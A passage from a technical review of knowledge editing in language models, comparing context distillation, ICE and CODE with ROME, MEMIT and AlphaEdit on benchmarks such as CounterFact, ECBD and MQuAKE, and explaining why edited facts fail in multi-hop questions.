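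A larger model doesn't always do better with the edit in its prompt either. In the 2023 tests on popular subjects, GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) scored 31.0% on logical generalization this way, while LLaMA (7 billion) scored 57.2%. Cohen and colleagues read 100 of each model's answers to such questions and found that GPT-3 declined to answer 49% of the time and LLaMA 28%. Some of the difference therefore reflects how readily each model answers a question that starts with "Imagine that", rather than how well it can reason from the edit.

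In context distillation, comparing the student with its prompted teacher on the same questions shows how much of the teacher's behavior the training transferred. However, if the teacher propagates the fact poorly, a student that matches it will too.

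## Direct comparisons of distilled and edited facts

Five studies from 2022 to 2026 use context distillation and editing to give models the same facts, then compare the models' answers to the same questions. Distillation usually does better on questions that require inference from the new fact, with a very large lead in the latest studies, but it does worse on some tests that ask only for the new object. The distilled models also had more training text, more computing time and sometimes an invented story that explained the new fact, so the lead alone doesn't show that distillation is the better way to store a fact.

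### A small test in 2022

Snell and colleagues tried fact editing in an appendix. For each of CounterFact's 34 relations, they picked one false fact and installed it in TK-Instruct, an 11-billion-parameter T5 model that they had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The teacher's prompt contained the new fact, an instruction to leave unrelated facts alone, and examples, with explanations, of questions that the fact does and does not affect.

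The scores below are the percentage of prompts on which a model gave the correct object a higher probability than the incorrect one. The correct object is the new one for paraphrases and the old one for neighboring facts, such as the location of the Louvre when the new fact is that the Eiffel Tower has moved.

| Model | Paraphrases | Neighboring facts |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 34 | 80 |
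| Teacher, with the fact in its prompt | 73 | 58 |
| Student after distillation | 79 | 48 |
| ROME | 89 | 74 |
| MEND | 65 | 38 |

ROME did better than distillation on both measures. The student's main weakness came from its teacher, which had already started to apply the new fact to neighboring ones. GPT-3 scored 75 on neighboring facts with the same prompt, so a more capable teacher might have produced a student that made this error less often. However, OpenAI's interface didn't allow Snell and colleagues to distill GPT-3.

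The paper warns against using the table to rank the methods because distillation used far more computation. It also doesn't specify which model produced the ROME and MEND scores. ROME was designed for GPT-style models, and T5 has a different architecture. The test shows that distillation can overwrite a fact, but not which method does so better.

### New entities and their definitions

Padmanabhan and colleagues instead compared the methods on facts that a model could add without contradicting anything. They distilled one-sentence definitions and tested the models on Entity Inferences and ECBD, the two gap-filling tests for new entities. Copying from the definition helps much more on Entity Inferences, because the definition contains the right answer for 92 of its 170 sentences, compared with only 29 of the 1,000 in ECBD.

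On Entity Inferences, they measured how often a model chose the right option, both for the new entity and for sentences about other entities. The scores for other entities show whether the update did damage:

| Method | GPT-Neo, new entity | GPT-Neo, other entities | GPT-2 XL, new entity | GPT-2 XL, other entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 34.1% | 34.1% | 32.9% | 32.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the definition | 57.7% | 18.3% | 62.9% | 24.1% |
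| Fine-tuning on the definition and continuations | 66.5% | 28.8% | 59.4% | 33.8% |
| MEND | 41.8% | 34.4% | – | – |
| Distillation, continuations by the model itself | 61.8% | 32.6% | 58.2% | 31.4% |
| Distillation, continuations by GPT-3.5 | 65.9% | 32.5% | 65.3% | 28.7% |
| Definition in the prompt | 60.0% | 34.1% | 64.1% | 32.9% |

Distillation clearly beat MEND and did about as well as the prompt. With GPT-3.5's continuations it did slightly better than the prompt, perhaps because GPT-3.5 had added information that wasn't in the definition. But GPT-Neo learned just as much from ordinary fine-tuning on those continuations, though this did somewhat more damage to its predictions about other entities. On this easier test, distillation therefore had only a small advantage over training on the same text.

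ECBD separates the methods better. The scores are perplexities, so lower is better:

| Method | GPT-Neo | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 31.0 | 8.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the definition | 28.5 | 9.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the definition and continuations | 28.9 | 8.9 |
| MEND | 35.2 | – |
| Distillation, continuations by the model itself | 26.0 | 8.0 |
| Distillation, continuations by GPT-3.5 | 25.3 | 7.8 |
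| Definition in the prompt | 21.9 | 7.2 |
| Another entity's definition in the prompt | 42.9 | 8.6 |

Distillation cut perplexity by 5.7 on GPT-Neo and 0.8 on LLaMA-2-7B, roughly three fifths of the prompt's reductions of 9.1 and 1.4. MEND raised perplexity by 4.2, while a single MEMIT edit lowered it slightly.

The extra text can't explain this result, because fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's continuations helped GPT-Neo less than half as much as distilling on them, and it made LLaMA-2 worse. A likely reason is that the continuations contain invented facts. GPT-3.5 continued the definition "NewJeans is a South Korean girl group formed by ADOR" with a made-up debut single called "NewJeans Anthem". GPT-Neo's own continuations were worse, and in one of them the group formed in 2013 as a joint venture between two other companies. Like the errors in the high-temperature answers that Kujanpää and colleagues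 used, these inventions do less harm in distillation than in fine-tuning, and distilling on continuations like these still cut GPT-Neo's perplexity by 5.0.

Distillation also helped with entities that the model already knew, such as SpaceX and Eminem. GPT-Neo's perplexity on sentences about them fell from 37.0 to 34.5 with distillation on its own continuations, but only to 36.6 with fine-tuning on the definitions. It was 31.7 with the definitions in the prompt.

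### Swapping the definition and the text

A distilled model might do better on ECBD simply because it has become used to sentences in the style of Wikipedia. To test this, Padmanabhan and colleagues replaced either the definition in the teacher's prompt or the continuations with those of other entities. The results are for GPT-Neo:

| Definition in the teacher's prompt | Continuations | Perplexity | Change |
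|---|---|---|---|
| Another entity's | The right entity's | 33.6 | +2.6 |
| The right entity's | Other entities' | 28.9 | −2.1 |
| The right entity's | Other entities', with the right name in front | 26.7 | −4.3 |
| The right entity's | The right entity's | 25.3 | −5.7 |

The definition matters most because it shapes the teacher's predictions, which the student learns from. Training on the right text with the wrong definition made the model worse than it had been before. Text about unrelated things still produced three quarters of the full gain, as long as the definition was right and each piece of text began with the entity's name. Suppose a sentence about a graphics chip follows the name Adam Jacobson. A teacher that has read that Jacobson was born in the U.S. will give some probability at each word to continuations about an American man, and the student learns from those probabilities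 even though the sentence is about the chip.

The gain of 2.1 without the name is harder to explain, and Padmanabhan and colleagues call it surprising. The student may have become more likely to predict the definition's content after any name. That would fit with its perplexity on unrelated sentences, which rose by 0.5 here but fell slightly in the other three settings.

Varied text still helps. With ten training steps in total, perplexity was 25.3 when the same continuation was repeated ten times and 23.5 with ten different ones. Two different continuations gave most of the improvement.

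Distillation also made the definition itself more likely, although the student never trained on it directly. Fine-tuning brought the definition's perplexity close to its minimum within five to ten steps but helped less with other sentences about the entity, so memorizing the definition was largely separate from being able to use it.

Padmanabhan and colleagues then gave the models facts about 10 to 150 entities at once. MEMIT began to raise perplexity when there were more than 25 entities, while distillation kept most of its benefit at 150. Predictions on unrelated sentences got worse for GPT-Neo but not for GPT-2 XL.

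MEMIT's failure at this scale is surprising because it had installed 10,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-J. It probably failed because of the form of the facts. Padmanabhan and colleagues had to split each definition into a subject, a relation and an object. For example, "Intel Arc is a brand of graphics processing units designed by Intel" could become the subject "Intel Arc", the relation "is a brand of" and the object "graphics processing units designed by Intel". MEMIT then has to make one vector produce the whole object phrase. ECBD tests a worthwhile use of definitions, but it is a poor test of how well MEMIT handles facts that suit it.

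### ROME's advantage on CounterFact

When Padmanabhan and colleagues used 150 false facts from CounterFact, the order changed. The model was GPT-2 XL, and efficacy is the share of facts for which it preferred the new object on the original prompt:

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Neighboring facts | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 19.3 | 23.7 | 53.7 | 26.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 92.0 | 10.5 | 25.8 |
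| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.3 | 42.7 | 40.9 | 51.8 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 95.3 | 13.8 | 32.3 |
| Distillation | 79.3 | 68.0 | 22.8 | 42.2 |

ROME's score on neighboring facts is far below the 75.4% that Meng and colleagues reported. This test is stricter because each prompt first repeats the edit, as in "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Louvre is in". Even the unedited model got only 53.7% right. Distillation has a higher combined score than ROME, though fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes scores higher than both. The combined score is a harmonic mean, so a low result on any measure lowers it sharply. Distillation's lead over ROME depends on giving damage to neighboring facts the same weight as the other measures.

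ROME has an advantage on efficacy and paraphrases because it chooses its new value vector to make the model produce the new object. A distilled student can only match its teacher, whose prompt contains a statement that contradicts what it learned in training. Padmanabhan and colleagues don't report how the prompted GPT-2 XL scored, so some of the student's failures may come from the teacher also failing to produce the new object. They suspect that blatantly false statements also cause more damage than definitions of new things. None of these measures tests propagation.

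### A target that moves during training

A prompted teacher that doubts the new fact is a problem for any form of distillation. Qi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Editing*, propose to train the answer in directly and let the teacher change along with the student. Their method, ICE, minimizes

$$L(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(x^* \mid q) + \lambda\, D_{KL}\left(p_\theta(\cdot \mid c, q) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid q)\right)$$

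where $q$ is the question, $x^*$ is the new answer and $c$ is a sentence stating the new fact. The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on the answer. The second is context distillation, except that the teacher uses the student's current weights. At each step ICE treats the teacher's predictions as fixed and moves only the student toward them, then recomputes the teacher from the updated weights. A teacher that at first resists "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" should resist less as the first term takes effect.

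With $\lambda = 1$, the model receives the fact, the question and the correct answer, and continues the text. It then trains on the answer and that continuation without the fact in its prompt. GPT-4 generated five wordings of each fact.

Qi and colleagues compared ICE with editing on Llama-2-7B-chat. Portability is the share of correct answers to rephrased or logically related questions, and locality is the share of unrelated answers that stay right. These are the results for recent facts and for false facts from Wikidata:

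| Method | Recent facts, portability | Recent facts, locality | False facts, portability | False facts, locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 36.6% | 30.4% | 42.5% | 21.1% |
| MEMIT | 37.0% | 29.3% | 44.2% | 19.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the answer | 59.3% | 41.5% | 72.4% | 40.8% |
| ICE | 61.0% | 46.4% | 73.5% | 45.9% |

ICE beat ROME by 24 points on recent facts and 31 on false ones. But ordinary fine-tuning of the same five layers scored within 2 points of ICE, so nearly all of the gap comes from training those layers by gradient descent, with or without a teacher.

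Qi and colleagues also tried ICE on the false facts with a frozen teacher. Portability was 70.1% when the continuations came from a model that had read the fact and 69.9% when they came from one that hadn't. The fact in the prompt made a clear difference only with the moving target, where portability was 73.5% with it and 67.3% without it. On a third dataset, ZsRE, changing $\lambda$ from 1.0 to 0.8 or 1.2 lowered portability by 3 to 4 points, which is more than ICE's lead over fine-tuning. On GPT-2 XL, ICE had lower portability than fine-tuning on all three datasets, although it beat ROME. Qi and colleagues expected weaker gains from a model that makes less use of its prompt.

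### Training on questions that need the fact

If the form of the loss matters little in ICE, the choice of training questions may matter more. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) test this in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* by distilling the same facts in two ways. One student trains on many wordings of the direct question, such as "Who is the current British prime minister?" The other trains on questions that use the fact as an intermediate step, such as "Who leads the country that the singer Adele comes from?" Both students learn from a teacher that reads a short invented news story about the changed fact.

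Most of their comparisons use Qwen3-32B, a much larger model than in the earlier studies. They made three sets of edits:

- FictBio has 38 plausible changes, mostly of political leaders and company heads, with invented people in the new roles.
- MQuAKE-CF has 341 false facts. Gao and colleagues removed impossible ones, such as the UK's move to Oceania.
- ReCoE has 3,263 false facts, with questions that require comparing, counting or sorting.

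The table gives the share of correct answers to questions that depend on the new facts, when the model answers without reasoning first:

| Method | FictBio | MQuAKE-CF | ReCoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 3.0% | 11.7% | 25.1% |
| MEMIT | 3.6% | 12.8% | 26.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 4.3% | 17.6% | 41.8% |
| ICE | 68.7% | 18.0% | 53.9% |
| Fine-tuning on direct questions | 86.5% | 23.7% | 28.8% |
| Distillation on direct questions | 88.7% | 36.0% | 65.5% |
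| Distillation on multi-step questions | 93.8% | 89.0% | 78.9% |

On FictBio, models edited with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit correctly answered 90% to 97% of the direct questions in their original wording. They failed when the question did not name the edited subject, for example when it asked for the head of government of Konishi Yukinaga's country instead of Japan's.

In the last three rows, replacing fine-tuning with distillation on the same kind of direct question added 2 points on FictBio, 12 on MQuAKE-CF and 37 on ReCoE. Switching to multi-step questions added another 5, 53 and 13. Distillation was thus the larger factor on ReCoE, but the choice of questions mattered far more on MQuAKE-CF. The gains from the first change can't be attributed to distillation alone, because the teacher had read a story, while the fine-tuned model trained only on the bare answers.

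The multi-step practice questions also resemble the test questions. On FictBio, the student practiced on about 55 of them per fact, and many identified a country through a person or a landmark, as the test questions do. When Gao and colleagues rewrote the test questions as true-or-false, multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank items, the score stayed at 94.1%, so the student hadn't just learned a phrasing. It may still have learned a familiar type of connection, as PropMEND did.

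A set of 32 handwritten questions tests general use better, because each one combines two or three new facts, while each training question targeted only one. The student distilled on multi-step questions got 71.9% of them right, compared with 62.5% for the one distilled on direct questions, 36.5% for fine-tuning and about 15% for MEMIT and AlphaEdit. When the models could reason before answering, the two distilled students reached 99.0% and 84.4%. The set is small, but the distilled students must have been able to combine facts they had learned separately.

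Reasoning had the opposite effect on edited models. When Qwen3 reasoned before answering the direct FictBio questions, its success rate fell from 90.3% to 5.3% for facts edited in with ROME, and from 96.5% to 17.5% for those edited in with AlphaEdit. The distilled student still answered 98.2% of the questions correctly with reasoning.

False facts were harder for distilled models too. A student trained only on the teacher's final answers scored 89.0% on MQuAKE-CF's multi-step questions when it answered directly, but 43.6% when it reasoned first. In one case it recalled the new spouse of Harry Kendall Thaw, described the marriage as fictional and went back to the old answer. Training on the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers raised the score with reasoning to 83.0%. But on the realistic changes in FictBio, training on the reasoning made results worse, because the student copied steps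 from the teacher that were irrelevant to the new question.

### Models that take back the new fact

*From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on this kind of retraction. It defines self-refutation as stating the new answer, explicitly denying it and ending on a different one. For example, a model edited to place the origin of cricket in Australia gave that answer, then wrote that the game had actually begun in England.

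The test for self-refutation uses two kinds of prompt. One asks the direct question and tells the model to think step by step. The other offers the old and new answers as options and asks the model to describe the subject first, which brings up what it has learned about the subject. The test includes only edits that the model had stated in reply to the direct question, and an edit counts as self-refuting if the model retracts it in any of several replies.

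Li and colleagues argue that self-refutation is a flaw in the idea of overwriting facts, whatever the method. As a control, they started an unedited model's reply with "The answer is" followed by the false answer, and let it continue. Qwen2.5-7B retracted the answer in 95.6% of cases. When the prompt also contained a story explaining how the fact had changed, the model retracted it in only 6.6%.

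The control doesn't support quite so broad a conclusion. An unedited model still stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, so it should correct a false sentence placed at the start of its reply. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the control doesn't erase the old fact, but reply that real edits may not erase much either. However, the same model refuted only 26% to 31% of its edits by MEMIT, AlphaEdit and EMMET, so those edits did more than place a false sentence in its reply. The drop to 6.6% is more informative because it shows that the model is much more likely to accept a surprising statement when the prompt gives a reason for it.

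### Distilling a story about the change

Li and colleagues' method, CODE, distills such a story. For the Eiffel Tower, the story might describe a diplomatic agreement under which workers dismantled the tower and rebuilt it in Rome. A language model writes the story as a news article that explains the change and states that the old answer is outdated. A second check rejects stories that are unclear or inconsistent.

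Training has two stages. In the first, the teacher, with the story in its prompt, writes several chains of reasoning for a direct question about the fact. Li and colleagues fine-tune the student on the chain that makes the original model most likely to give the new answer. The second stage is on-policy context distillation. The student writes its own replies without the story, and training moves its predictions at each token toward the teacher's, using forward KL.

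They tested CODE on false facts from MQuAKE, using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Three of the other methods need a short introduction. EMMET extends ROME's exact constraint to many facts at once. WISE stores edits in a separate copy of some of the model's weights and decides for each question whether to use it. CaKE trains a model on generated examples in which it has to use the new fact in multi-step reasoning. For a fair comparison with CaKE, Li and colleagues also trained a version of CODE with similar additional examples. The table covers two-step questions:

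| Method | Llama, correct answers | Llama, self-refutation | Qwen, correct answers | Qwen, self-refutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 10.3% | 24.2% | 31.3% | 29.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 14.0% | 29.4% | 31.3% | 30.8% |
| EMMET | 18.5% | 22.9% | 34.0% | 25.9% |
| WISE | 35.0% | 19.3% | 7.8% | 74.5% |
| CODE without the story | 14.8% | 22.7% | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| CODE | 67.0% | 6.5% | 75.3% | 5.8% |
| CaKE | 69.3% | 14.3% | 87.8% | 28.6% |
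| CODE with additional examples | 79.3% | 3.2% | 77.3% | 2.2% |

CODE beat the methods above it by a wide margin and retracted far fewer facts. On four-step questions, it scored 61.0% with Llama and 75.5% with Qwen, compared with 3.5% and 18.5% for MEMIT. With Qwen, CaKE answered more questions correctly than either version of CODE, although it used no distillation. CaKE's training examples required the model to use the new fact, as the multi-step questions of Gao and colleagues did.

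### Separating the story from the distillation

The row for CODE without the story comes closest to showing the source of the gain. Li and colleagues removed the story from both stages, which leaves ordinary on-policy distillation of the bare fact. With Llama, accuracy fell from 67.0% to 14.8%, below EMMET's, so the story accounts for all of CODE's lead on that model. With Qwen, accuracy fell only from 75.3% to 62.0%, still 28 points above EMMET's, so about two thirds of the lead remained.

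The results for self-refutation are more consistent. Llama distilled without the story retracted facts about as often as Llama edited with MEMIT or EMMET, and Qwen distilled without the story retracted them more often than Qwen edited with any method except WISE. Distillation by itself therefore doesn't stop a model from retracting a false fact, and most of the reduction in retractions comes from the story.

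But the story helps little without distillation. When Li and colleagues stopped after the first stage, in which the student trains on reasoning that the story inspired, the models answered only 5.0% and 11.0% of the two-step questions correctly. With the second stage alone, they reached 12.0% and 31.0%. On-policy training is slow when the student seldom writes the new answer, and the first stage makes the student write it more often. This may also be why reverse KL worked about as well as forward KL in CODE, unlike in the tests with random codes, where the student started with no information about the answer.

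Gao and colleagues also replaced their stories with bare facts, which lowered scores on recall and multi-step questions for every form of distillation they tried. One cause was that the teacher, given a bare fact, would write in its reasoning that the user wanted it to accept a statement that conflicted with its knowledge. A student trained on such reasoning learns to treat the fact as something a user has asked it to assume.

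The invented story helps, but when the new fact is false, the model also learns the story's other false details. When asked why the new answer is right, a CODE model reproduced the invented explanation for 70.3% of successful two-step edits with Llama and 86.5% with Qwen. For example, a model that accepts Australia as the birthplace of cricket this way has also learned about colonial documents from the 1790s that never existed. When a fact has really changed, a genuine news report could replace the invented story, as Li and colleagues point out, and the additional details would be true.

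### How fair the comparisons are

Distillation gives a model more to learn from than ROME, which receives one sentence and optimizes one vector. Padmanabhan and colleagues trained on five continuations per entity, five times each. For FictBio, Gao and colleagues used about 55 questions per fact, with three answers to each, and 0.6 GPU hours per fact with Qwen3-32B. CODE took 569 seconds for a single edit on a consumer graphics card, or 55 seconds per edit in a batch of 90. A developer who has to correct thousands of facts quickly may reasonably prefer a method that takes less compute, even if it propagates them less.

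Using additional text is fair if a method makes better use of it, but the comparison then has to include fine-tuning on the same text. When Padmanabhan and colleagues made that comparison, distillation clearly beat fine-tuning on ECBD. ICE barely beat fine-tuning in its own tests. Gao and colleagues' results fall in between, with distillation helping a little on realistic changes and more on false facts. Overall, there is evidence that matching a teacher's full predictions helps, but it is much weaker than the gaps between distillation and ROME suggest.

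Editing methods also had some avoidable handicaps. Definitions don't fit the form that MEMIT requires, but Gao and colleagues and Li and colleagues used simple statements, which do. Gao and colleagues installed all the facts in each set together, which suits MEMIT and AlphaEdit but not ROME. None of the five studies gave an editor the consequences of a fact as additional edits. For example, an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome could be accompanied by edits that its country is Italy and its river is the Tiber. A distilled student trained on multi-step questions gets equivalent help. The additional edits still wouldn't cover unanticipated questions, but they would show how much of the gap is due to this training.

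The choice of test can also favor one method. CounterFact measures whether a model prefers the new object, which ROME optimizes directly. ECBD measures how well a model continues text about an entity, which is close to what distillation trains it to do. None of the five studies reports how a distilled model scores on the six criteria of RippleEdits. The Wikidata questions in Qi and colleagues' tests are probably the nearest substitute, but their portability score combines rewordings with logical consequences. Testing every method on RippleEdits with the same text, and scoring answers copied from the edit separately, would show whether a distilled model can infer consequences that the training text never mentioned.

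## Why facts written into weights often fail in multi-step questions

Suppose a model has learned that Adam Jacobson was born in the U.S. and is asked for the currency of his birth country. If it answers without writing anything first, it must do two lookups in one pass through its layers, first from Jacobson to the U.S. (the bridge entity) and then from the U.S. to the dollar. Information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so the second lookup can use only the layers after the one where the first lookup finishes.

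Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, traced this process in six LLaMA and Pythia models. They wrote queries such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and dropped those that a model could answer with part of the query missing. They then copied hidden states into another prompt, which gets a model to name and describe an entity, to find out which entity each state encoded. In LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity (John Lennon) first appeared at layer 8.9 on average, at the last token of "Imagine". The answer (Yoko Ono) appeared at layer 13.5, at the end of the query. When the model got both facts right separately but answered the query wrongly, these averages rose to 11.9 and 17.2. The method found the bridge entity at "Imagine" in only 46% of this model's queries, so the averages cover only part of the data.

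Biran and colleagues then moved a hidden state from a later layer back to an earlier one, so the model had more layers left to process it. For 32% to 66% of the failed queries, depending on the model and the token, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. They found these pairs by trying many and checking the results, so a fixed pair would correct fewer queries. Still, many of the failures seem to happen because no remaining layer can do the second lookup, not because the model lacks the fact.

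Writing out the intermediate step removes this limit. Once the model has written "the U.S.", those words are part of its input and pass through every layer, starting from the first. Finding the currency then takes only one step.

### ROME at different depths

A ROME edit changes one layer and responds to the key at the last token of the subject's name. For example, an edit might move the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The question "Which river flows through the Eiffel Tower's city?" names the tower, so the edit can act, but the model must retrieve Rome early enough to look up the Tiber in later layers. The question "Which city has the tower from the 1889 World's Fair?" doesn't name the tower, so the model must first work out that it is the Eiffel Tower. If it does so after the edited layer, the edit comes too early to help.

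He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, tested both situations with GPT-J, which has 28 layers. They used 240 MQuAKE questions in which the edited fact comes first, as in the river question, and 359 in which it comes second, as in the World's Fair question. Example answers in the prompt discouraged the model from writing out its reasoning. The last column gives a separate CounterFact score, the share of neighboring facts for which the model still preferred the old answer:

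| Edited layers | Edited fact comes first | Edited fact comes second | Neighboring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 76.3% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 6.7% | 69.3% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 8.9% | 65.6% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 65.6% |
| 5, 10, 20 | 27.9% | 12.5% | 50.8% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 17.0% |

No single layer suits both kinds of question. He and colleagues call this failure "hopping too late", after the earlier paper.

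Late edits also carry over poorly to new wordings. When the edited fact came first, the model answered 92.5% of rephrased direct questions after an edit at layer 5 but only 31.7% after one at layer 20. This is partly because the cosine similarity between the subject's keys in the original and rephrased prompts fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25, so a late edit takes effect for fewer wordings.

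The edited model also tends to stop at the intermediate answer, "Rome", when the question asks about the river. He and colleagues measured this by removing the intermediate answer from the model's output. This raised the number of correct answers from 85 to 121 in the model edited at layer 5, but only from 121 to 125 in the unedited model.

Redundant editing, a proposed remedy, writes the same fact into several layers. With six layers, the average score over the two kinds of question rose from 16.1% to 31.6%. The whole gain came from questions in which the edited fact comes second, while scores on the other kind fell by 5 points. The model also kept few neighboring facts, and its text became repetitive, with a fluency score of 290 instead of 621.

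The gain probably overstates how much better the model chains facts, because the right answer is the new object when the edited fact comes second. A score of 17% on neighboring facts suggests the model had become much too likely to give new objects.

### Facts learned by ordinary training

Facts learned through fine-tuning fail in much the same way. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented marriages and birthplaces, with 30 wordings of each question and answer. The training data also included solved two-step questions about some of the people. On two-step questions about the others, the models did well when they wrote out the steps but scored no better than chance when they answered directly.

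The order in which the layers store the facts can't be the whole explanation. If facts were stored in random layers, about half of all pairs would be in a usable order by luck. Balesni and colleagues forced the right order in Llama 3 by training facts about marriages into the lower layers and facts about birthplaces into higher ones, but direct answers stayed close to chance.

Two-step questions may fail because the model represents the bridge entity, which links the two facts, in a form the second step can't use. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an output, while training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to use "Hay" as an input. The model's state when it is about to write a name can differ from its state after reading that name, so it may not trigger the next lookup. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar mismatch,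 in which lower layers build the bridge entity correctly but upper layers have mostly learned to turn it into an output. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025), adding a trivial task that maps each bridge entity to itself was enough to make two-step answers work on synthetic data.

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) proves for its theoretical setting that a model trained separately on A→B and B→C cannot go directly from A to C. Real models do better when one of the facts is old, meaning they learned it before the new training. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 facts such as an invented person's favorite programming language, then asked who created that person's favorite language. The model recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones, but it answered only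 roughly 20% of the two-step questions directly. The question about Jacobson's currency is of this easier type, because the U.S. currency is an old fact.

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, studied six fine-tuned models that recalled at least 97% of new biomedical and academic facts but answered only 5% to 18% of the questions that chain two of them. To look for the missing information, they copied the subject's hidden state from one layer to another within the same model, much as Biran and colleagues had done. With the best choice of layers, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on biomedical facts from 12.4% to 50.4%. Copying the state for an unrelated fact raised it to only 19.4%, so most of the gain came from the right fact reaching a layer that could use it. Prompting the model to reason step by step gave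 39.0%.

Dai and colleagues also tracked two facts during training. At first, a copied state helped only between certain layers, but the range of useful layers widened as training continued. For one fact, the range grew until the model needed no copying, while for the other it stopped growing before that point. They attribute this to the loss, which is close to zero once the model can recall a fact and so hardly changes the weights after that.

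So the failure isn't peculiar to rank-one edits, although they add a limit of their own by tying the fact to one subject's key.

### Writing a fact in the form the model reads

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, argues that fine-tuned models can still do the second lookup, but the bridge entity doesn't reach it in a usable form. The main test uses 213 MQuAKE questions in which an edited fact comes first and an unedited one second. A typical edit makes someone a citizen of Japan, and the question is who the head of state is in that person's country of citizenship.

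Shi tested where the second lookup takes in the bridge entity by replacing the hidden state at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of [person's name]" with the unedited model's state after reading "Japan" in "This is about Japan". In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the replacement helped most at layers 2 to 10 and helped little at late layers. Blocking attention to the phrase from layer 24 onward made almost no difference, so the model had finished reading it by then.

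The fine-tuned models could say "Japan" when asked directly, but fine-tuning hadn't made the state of the phrase that refers to Japan resemble the state for Japan anywhere in that range. At layer 24, the relative squared distance between the two states rose from 0.70 before fine-tuning to 0.79 after it. When Shi put the right state in by hand, models trained by the existing fine-tuning methods improved from 21–28% to about 54%.

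Shi's method, LEGIBLE, adds a term to ordinary fine-tuning that corrects this:

$$L_{\text{read}} = \frac{\|h_t(d) - e_t(o)\|^2}{\|e_t(o)\|^2}$$

For Jacobson, $d$ would be a description such as "Adam Jacobson's country of birth", and $h_t(d)$ would be the edited model's state after layer $t$ at the end of that description. The target $e_t(o)$ is the unedited model's state after processing "the U.S." in a neutral sentence. Layer $t$ is where the model finishes processing the phrase. Another term keeps the model's state unchanged for the same description applied to three other people. Training uses no two-step questions.

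The table gives accuracy on the 213 questions, and the last column the share of facts about the same relation that Qwen2.5 still answered correctly:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Neighboring facts, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit, original facts | 54% | 51% | 52% | – |
| Fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% | 42% |
| CaKE | 27% | 34% | 31% | 39% |
| Self-distillation | 34% | 38% | 38% | 43% |
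| AlphaEdit | 53% | 46% | 48% | 98% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% | 66% |

With LEGIBLE, the models chained new facts more often than their original ones. The scoring was generous because it accepted a valid answer anywhere in the reply to either of two forms of the question. Under a stricter rule that rejects replies naming the bridge entity or the old answer, Qwen2.5 scored 50% with LEGIBLE, 35% on its original facts and 15% after fine-tuning.

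The best evidence for Shi's explanation comes from an experiment that changed only the target. Pulling the phrase toward the vector that makes the model write the new country's name scored 22% to 23%, worse than plain fine-tuning. With its original target, the method also helped with invented people, raising Qwen2.5's accuracy from 8% to 34% on one test set from Controlled RippleEdit, the dataset with Jacobson's story. The model still got most of those questions wrong, so they need more than a better bridge.

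AlphaEdit scores better here than on multi-step questions elsewhere, probably because all 213 questions name the edited subject and AlphaEdit writes into early layers, where models normally retrieve facts about a subject. On a separate set of questions, where only the second fact had changed and the edited subject was not named, it scored between 6% and 12%, while LEGIBLE scored between 73% and 94%. A benchmark that mixes the two kinds of question will therefore make locate-and-edit methods look weak on both, although much of their weakness is on the second kind.

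### Gradient similarity and spread to the wrong facts

Another line of work asks which related facts an edit will affect. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, propose that an edit spreads between two facts when raising the probability of either would push the weights in similar directions. Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine similarity between the two gradients:

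$$\text{GradSim}(x, y) = \cos\left(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\right)$$

Here $q_x$ and $a_x$ are the question and answer for one fact, and $q_y$ and $a_y$ those for the other. A short calculation shows why this could matter. If training moves the weights a small step $\eta$ along the gradient for $x$, the probability of $a_y$ changes by about

$$\eta\, \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x) \cdot \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)$$

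This is positive when the gradients point in similar directions and zero when they are at right angles. For a single weight matrix and a single token, each gradient is an outer product $\delta u^T$, as in PropMEND, and the product of two such gradients is

$$(\delta_x \cdot \delta_y)(u_x \cdot u_y)$$

The second factor is the overlap between keys that also limits a rank-one edit.

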